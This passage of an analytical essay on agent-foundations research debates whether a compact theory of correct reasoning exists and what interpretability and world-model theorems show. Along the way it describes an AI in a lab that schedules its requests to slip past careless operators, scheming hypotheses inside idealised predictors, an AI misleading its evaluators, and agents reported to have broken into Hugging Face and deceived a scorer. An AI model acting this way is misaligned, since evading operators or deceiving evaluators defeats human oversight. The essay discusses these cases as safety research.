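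In the release case, designers could build a separate part only to estimate how likely the five experiments are to miss the flaw. This part needs information about the experiments and the model. If it also represented which reviewers were tired, the designers would know that something was wrong, even if all its inferences were valid. They couldn't apply this test to the part that writes the report, because writing a good report requires thinking about its readers. The test depends on dividing the work into parts with narrow tasks, and a theory of correct inference doesn't explain how to do that.

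Solomonoff induction is an awkward case for this answer. By definition, its predictor considers every program, so the computations containing worlds with scheming inhabitants belong there and don't stand out. However, because the theory was explicit, Christiano could find the problem by thinking about the definition, without running anything, and Wyeth could then identify the assumption responsible. Nobody can yet examine a large trained network in this way, which seems a better argument for explicit theories than any guarantee they provide.

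Designers would also have to build the system to fit the theory, or find the theory's parts inside a system they had trained. If they could explain what 99% of the weights did in a trained network with a trillion weights, 10 billion would remain unexplained. AlphaGo's policy network could propose expert moves with only millions of weights, so the unexplained part could hold a capable planner. The answer therefore works best for systems that people design from the start to match a theory, and least well for those that companies are building now.

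### Keeping an AI away from dangerous subjects

If designers can't recognise every dangerous thought, they could try to keep an AI away from the subjects where such thoughts arise. On Arbital, Yudkowsky has described a "behaviorist" AI that doesn't model other minds except in a few crude ways its designers have approved. It could learn that people leave a building when the alarm rings, without representing what any of them believes or fears.

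Such an AI wouldn't create detailed simulated people who might suffer. It would struggle to work out what would persuade its programmers. It also wouldn't think about what distant civilisations want it to do, which would prevent the attacks that Christiano and Matolcsi describe.

In the flood case, the city would have to model its residents more like a flow, using average speeds and street widths. Suppose the best plan from this cruder model saved 400 people instead of 500. Under the restriction, 100 more people would die, but the city would avoid 10 million simulated drownings. Many people would accept that trade if there were a serious chance that simulated people can suffer.

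The restriction is a much greater handicap for other tasks. The AI couldn't negotiate or teach well. It couldn't predict what Ruth would approve of after a week's thought, so it couldn't be the kind of agent Christiano proposed. It would also be little use for research on AI systems that might deceive people, which Yudkowsky thought would require thinking about people and other AIs. A restricted AI is most attractive for problems that hardly involve people, such as proving theorems or designing materials.

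Even then, a behaviorist AI might not be safe, as Soares' lab story suggests. The AI in the story found its schedule from the pattern of delays and from a single number for how carefully each operator checked. A behaviorist AI might be allowed to use numbers that crude. It could learn that requests sent on certain days after a dozen small ones go through quickly, and so get around the operators without representing them as people with minds.

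It is also hard to keep an AI from noticing one particular truth. *Truth and Advantage* explains that "truths are all tangled together", and that much of intelligence consists of working out truths from faint hints. The lab's developers had removed every memory of an interruption, but the delays still showed that something happened to long instructions. To hide that as well, they would have had to remove the delays, and the AI would then have planned its experiments badly.

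A milder proposal would let an AI think about almost anything but make it reluctant to rebuild its picture of the world around the idea that it is in a simulation. When this reluctance conflicts with its other aims, the AI stops and asks a person. In the discussion of Xu's essay, a critic replied that an AI that stops at every small conflict will never do anything. If it tolerates small conflicts, a hostile hypothesis that explains the data much better than its rivals will eventually outweigh the reluctance. This second problem depends on the hypothesis having such an advantage, which is the unsettled part of Christiano's argument.

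### What the theory would need besides correctness

To expose dangerous thoughts, a theory would have to connect each computation to the goal it serves. Logic can confirm that a certain weekday is the best time to send instructions to a lab, but someone also has to find out whether "best" means fastest for the lab or least likely to be read carefully. Nobody has a general method for finding a goal in a trained network. If people designed the system themselves, they could require the goal of every search to be written in a form they can read.

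The theory would also have to restrict what goes into the reasoner's hypotheses. Wyeth's diagnosis suggests starting with a predictor that models itself as part of the world. That would remove one reason for taking scheming civilisations seriously, but nobody has shown that it would remove them all. The theory would need an account of harm too. Without one, it would give no grounds for rejecting a plan that achieved its stated goal perfectly but drowned 10 million simulated people in the process.

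The hardest addition may be an account of how harmless steps combine. In computer security, taint tracking labels certain data and everything a program computes from them. If the AI in the lab had worked this way, a label on facts about the operators would have carried over to the abstract network and then to the schedule. A reviewer would have seen that the timing depended on who was checking, even though no single thought was deceptive. Deciding what to label is difficult because the operators load the machines, answer the messages and cause the delays. A strict rule would soon label most of what the AI knew about the lab, while a loose one would miss the delays that gave the operators away.

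## Whether there is a compact theory to find

Designers could use a theory with all these additions only if people could write it down and check it. An account of correct reasoning with a billion special cases would be about as hard to inspect as a trained network. In 2018 Richard Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the expectation that a short account exists. Researchers disagree about this expectation and also about what exactly they are disagreeing about, which is why Issa Rice, coauthor of Rice and Manheim, called a page on his wiki *Something like realism about rationality*.

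### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness, and a realist about rationality expects reasoning to be more like momentum. Scientists need both quantities. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the same short formula works for a snooker ball and a planet. Fitness, roughly how well an organism survives and reproduces, has no such formula. Thick fur helps a fox in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, and its value also depends on the fox's other traits, its prey and its parasites. To calculate fitness from scratch, a biologist would have to describe the whole animal and its surroundings. Biology still has useful generalisations, but they are not as short or exact as the formula for momentum.

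Ngo doubted at the time that there was a compact theory to find. Human and animal intelligence looked messy to him, and so did neural networks, the closest copy anyone had built. He admitted that people reason well about subjects their ancestors never encountered, which suggests some general principle. But animals can also thrive in new environments, as rabbits did in Australia, and that doesn't make their fitness any easier to formalise.

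The dispute extends to ethics. A friend told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in one's moral preferences was like accepting that 51 is prime. Ngo thought it was more like having slightly inconsistent tastes in food. If Ngo was right, there may be no single answer to what a person would want after ideal reflection, and coherent extrapolated volition would have no definite target.

By 2020 Ngo preferred to describe the disagreement as being about how much people can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AIs they are worried about. Chess shows how this differs from the question of whether a compact theory exists. Shannon's tree is a short, exact account of perfect play, but it doesn't predict which blunders a particular program will make. Reasoning could have a compact ideal too, and designers might still learn little from it about a trained model.

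### Simple rules or many learned tricks

Taylor listed the intuitions behind MIRI's research and Christiano's, and found all of them at least somewhat convincing. She thought the one about questions without quick feedback was particularly important. Developers can train a system on many answers if people can score each one with less than about two weeks of work. But people also reach good conclusions when nobody can check the answer directly. Astronomers, for example, make predictions about distant galaxies using rules of inference they learned from much nearer objects. If simple rules still work there, somebody may be able to write them down. Christiano mostly agreed, and favoured theoretical work on this problem.

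Taylor also described the intuition that a confusing ability can have a simple principle behind it. In a two-player game, for example, a player can choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule people could have found by noticing how they think when they play. Developers who skip such analysis may remain confused about the ability. A network trained to predict mathematical facts must deal with logical uncertainty somehow, but its developers don't learn how.

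The opposing intuition is that cognition is as messy as biology. AI researchers have often tried to work out how people do something and turn it into a formal procedure, but this hasn't always produced the most capable systems. Deep learning, in which systems learn their own rules, has done better. The astronomers' success also fits this view, because a method can generalise widely without being short. Their rules might be thousands of learned habits that happen to work well together.

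### Which arguments depend on the answer

Rice examined which arguments for agent design fail if reasoning resembles fitness. The claim that the research is of some use would still easily hold. The hope of becoming less confused would partly hold, since a biologist who understands natural selection is better off than one who doesn't, even if neither can calculate a fox's fitness. Building a transparent planner from the ground up requires reasoning to be more like momentum for at least one kind of reasoner, and predicting every AI that anyone builds requires that for every kind. If reasoning resembles fitness, Soares's hope for transparent boxes is therefore more likely to fail than Demski's wish for clearer concepts.

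Shah objected that imprecise theories would have to apply first to machine learning and then, through it, to advanced AI. A reader of Rice's analysis answered that every simplification loses something, and that a good theory lets people calculate how much. The classical formula for momentum, for example, leaves out a correction from relativity, but an engineer can calculate that for an airliner the correction is less than one part in a trillion and ignore it. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the error in treating a trained network as an ideal reasoner.

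Another reader suggested a compromise based on Q-learning, in which an agent learns how much reward each action leads to. Researchers have proved that the basic version converges on the right values under suitable conditions. Deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, has no such known guarantee, but its designers knew which algorithm they were imitating. Safety researchers could likewise look for an algorithm they can prove safe, even if it is impractical, then build a practical one that resembles it. This would require a precise theory of only one ideal system.

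### Dewey's doubts

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey raised a more practical objection. He had found no case in which anyone used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or to design a system that avoided the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came close to such descriptions, but they didn't seem to apply to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but that was a much weaker benefit than MIRI had in mind. He also doubted that describing a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction would help anyone understand how it might fail.

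Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the programme either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey recognised that work can be neglected for social reasons, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers supported it. But the reviewers had mostly understood the papers, so he didn't think poor communication explained their reaction.

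He gave about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI. He first put the chance that it would significantly help at 20%, then lowered it to 10% to account for other safety research. He was about 75% confident that other approaches, especially learning to reason from humans, were more promising, and he thought the theory would have little left to contribute if one of them succeeded.

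Dewey didn't show a calculation for his 10%. If other research had a 75% chance of making the theory unnecessary, and this were independent of whether the theory works, the result would be 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. His 10% implies that other research would make the theory unnecessary in half of the cases where it could help. A figure above 5% is reasonable, because the theory is most likely to help where learning from humans has problems.

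Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as tree search and penalties for complexity. He pointed instead to Bayes, Shannon and Turing. Bayesian arguments help machine learning researchers justify their methods, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. Bayes, Shannon and Turing are better precedents for useful theory than AIXI, but their work supports looking for separate tools more than for a complete description of a reasoner.

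### Long tasks without a theory

Much of Dewey's remaining confidence in the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the systems of 2017. Developers have since built today's models by training much larger neural networks. METR tracks their progress by the length of the tasks they complete in half of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could handle tasks of about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

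That figure is a lower bound, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. And a model that succeeds half the time is far from being able to get a plan right on the first attempt with justified confidence. But these caveats are far too small to offset an increase from minutes to many hours.

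Developers achieved it without a general theory of correct reasoning. This fits Taylor's premise that good reasoning would arise in subsystems and counts against the expectation that theory would shape the design of the first very capable systems. By Dewey's argument, it should also lower the chance that MIRI's theory applies to those systems.

Success in building AI systems without a theory of correct reasoning doesn't settle whether a compact theory exists, because we would expect that success either way. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824, and that theory turned out to be short and exact. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years, but nobody has found a formula for fitness. Better evidence has to come from looking for regularities in the systems people have built.

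### Bayes' rule inside trained networks

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a formal account of ideal prediction to work out what they should find inside a trained network, then looked for it. In one example, a machine repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol.

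If she sees 01, she knows that the random bit comes next. If she sees 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the 0 or the 1 of the machine's cycle. In both cases, the next symbol has an even chance of being 0. But the symbol following it is certain to be 0 if she saw 01, and has only a one in four chance of being 0 if she saw 10. An ideal predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even though its next prediction is the same in both.

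Researchers call the observer's probabilities her belief state. With three hidden positions, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for a process called Mess3 the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols from Mess3 without showing it the hidden positions. They looked for a two-dimensional pattern in the transformer's 64-dimensional internal activity that matched the ideal beliefs, and they found the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed, so the fitting method alone hadn't produced it.

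They also used a process that prints two random bits and then a third that depends on both. In this process, different beliefs often lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched differences in next-symbol predictions (0.31), so the network had kept information that helps predict only later symbols.

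These processes had only three to five hidden states, and the researchers didn't test whether the network carries out Bayes' rule or reaches similar beliefs another way. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on six open language models. The researchers gave the models long strings from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. After the models had processed thousands of symbols, the researchers could read the ideal beliefs from the models' internal activity, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant activity with activity representing an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, which suggests that the models use this information.

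However, the researchers chose processes that the models could learn to predict well. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five symbols, so its output didn't fully reflect the beliefs the researchers could read inside it.

Real text would need far more hidden states. Ten independent three-state processes have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combined states, but a network that tracks each process separately needs only 20 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers track independent parts separately. Even when the parts depend on one another, transformers first treat them as independent, which loses information, and then gradually correct this. The faulty release report contains a similar mistake about its five experiments. Nobody has shown that the two mistakes have the same cause, but researchers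 could test whether they do.

This work partly answers Dewey, because the researchers derived a prediction from a formal account of reasoning and confirmed it in trained models. But their account covers prediction, not goals or actions, and they haven't used it to fix a deployed system. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents and repeats a warning that a model can pass standard tests for a world model while its internal state is incoherent.

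### What a capable agent must have learned

A theorem about agents that act comes closer to MIRI's subject. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They showed this by recovering the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 30% of the time. Researchers let it choose between trying to have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes and trying to have it open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice switches when k reaches about 30. The researchers can estimate the probability from the value of k at which the choice switches, without looking inside the robot.

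Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ the researchers' estimate. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to n steps, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, if an agent is half as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.09 when n is 101 and about 0.01 when n is 10,001. An agent that only pursues immediate results needs no such knowledge. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method also worked well on average for agents that failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

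The theorem is short and exact, and it applies regardless of the agent's training, so it looks more like momentum than fitness. Richens and colleagues contrast it with the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for a similar conclusion. Under the older theorem, an agent could count as having a model of its environment even if it always took the same action.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything in their environment. It also proves a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

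The guarantee is weak for rare disasters, where safety most depends on it. Suppose an action causes a disaster once in 1,000 tries, the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, and n is 101. The permitted error is then about 0.006, six times the true probability, so the agent may not have learned that the disaster can happen at all, even if its model of common events is accurate.

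Richens and colleagues hope people could extract world models from capable agents and use those models to check plans. This might help with the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, whose world model might otherwise exist only inside the AI. But their method works only if the agent really tries to achieve the goals it is given. In the deliberate version of the release case, people don't know the AI's goal, and the AI could choose its answers to mislead them.

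The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that one can regard even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. The theorem is a short statement about all capable agents, but what an agent has learned may be as complicated as its environment, so the theorem doesn't provide a short description of how any of them thinks.

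### Mathematics, science or something between

Cifuentes works at Dovetail, a research group that studies agents mathematically. His colleague Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations* (2025), describes the work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand something in the real world, but he does it by proving theorems. He runs no experiments because very powerful agents don't exist yet, building one to study would be too dangerous, and he doesn't think existing models show what he is trying to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only the right concepts.

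Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation, which Turing worked out in 1936 without experimenting on electronic computers. Altair thought Turing had wanted to help people build better machines, but a reader pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic and that his theory became useful for machines later. This weakens the comparison a little, because Altair needs a theory that fits powerful AI and can't count on one developed for another purpose happening to fit.

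In the longest reply, a critic argued that such successes are a biased sample, because people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. Computation may have been unusually easy to formalise, and many other intuitive ideas have proved harder. The critic also argued that researchers do have something to experiment on, since people are partly rational agents and language models are cheap to test. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it to explain the first dangerous AI.

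Another participant answered that Einstein, Galileo and Szilard made great progress with thought experiments, and that most laboratory experiments lead nowhere too. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because scientists then tested them. The critic seems right, and Altair partly agrees. He told a reader who compared his field to string theory that he wants testable predictions about current and near-future systems. But after a little over three years of work, he had no theory that made any, and he thought it might take a few more years.

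His reason for not experimenting has weakened since he wrote the essay. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a goal for days, cooperated and tried to deceive a scorer. They may still be far from the agents he has in mind, but they behave enough like them to give a general theory of agency something to explain.

Some replies suggest a middle position. One reader mentioned Kleiber's law, the finding that an animal's energy use rises with the 3/4 power of its weight, so an animal 16 times heavier uses about eight times as much energy. Biologists observed the pattern first, and researchers later derived it from how bodies distribute resources. Biology has no formula for fitness, but it has a few regularities like this. Another participant expects no final theory of thinking, only a growing field that already includes the work of Pascal, Gödel, Turing and Chomsky.

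Ngo has changed his mind since 2018. In a comment reproduced in the discussion of *Agent foundations*, he says that he now accepts something very close to what he used to call realism about rationality, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence about economies and political systems can help explain AI systems, and vice versa. His change of mind is a reason to take realism seriously, but he is describing a theory he expects people to find, not one already found.

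### What would change people's minds

Dewey said the evidence most likely to persuade him would be somebody using a complete formal description to understand or improve a real AI system. Researchers could attempt a smaller version of this by building on the work on belief states. They could train a model to predict the results of five experiments that share a hidden assumption, and calculate in advance what its internal activity should look like if it treats the experiments as independent and if it doesn't. If they could then identify models that would misjudge the combined evidence, and correct those models beforehand, sceptics would have good reason to reconsider. The case would be much stronger if this worked on a large model reading ordinary scientific reports.

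Realists should become less confident if such predictions keep failing outside small artificial processes, and especially if several equally capable models turn out to handle evidence in quite different ways, with no common account that predicts their mistakes. The theorem by Richens and colleagues wouldn't rule out the second result, because agents can learn the same facts about the world and still reason about them differently.

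A realist could reply that these models are too weak or too badly trained to reveal the principles of good reasoning. That reply was more plausible when models could work for only a few minutes. If a theory applies only to minds far more capable than any people can examine, designers would first have to rely on it for the system where a mistake would matter most.
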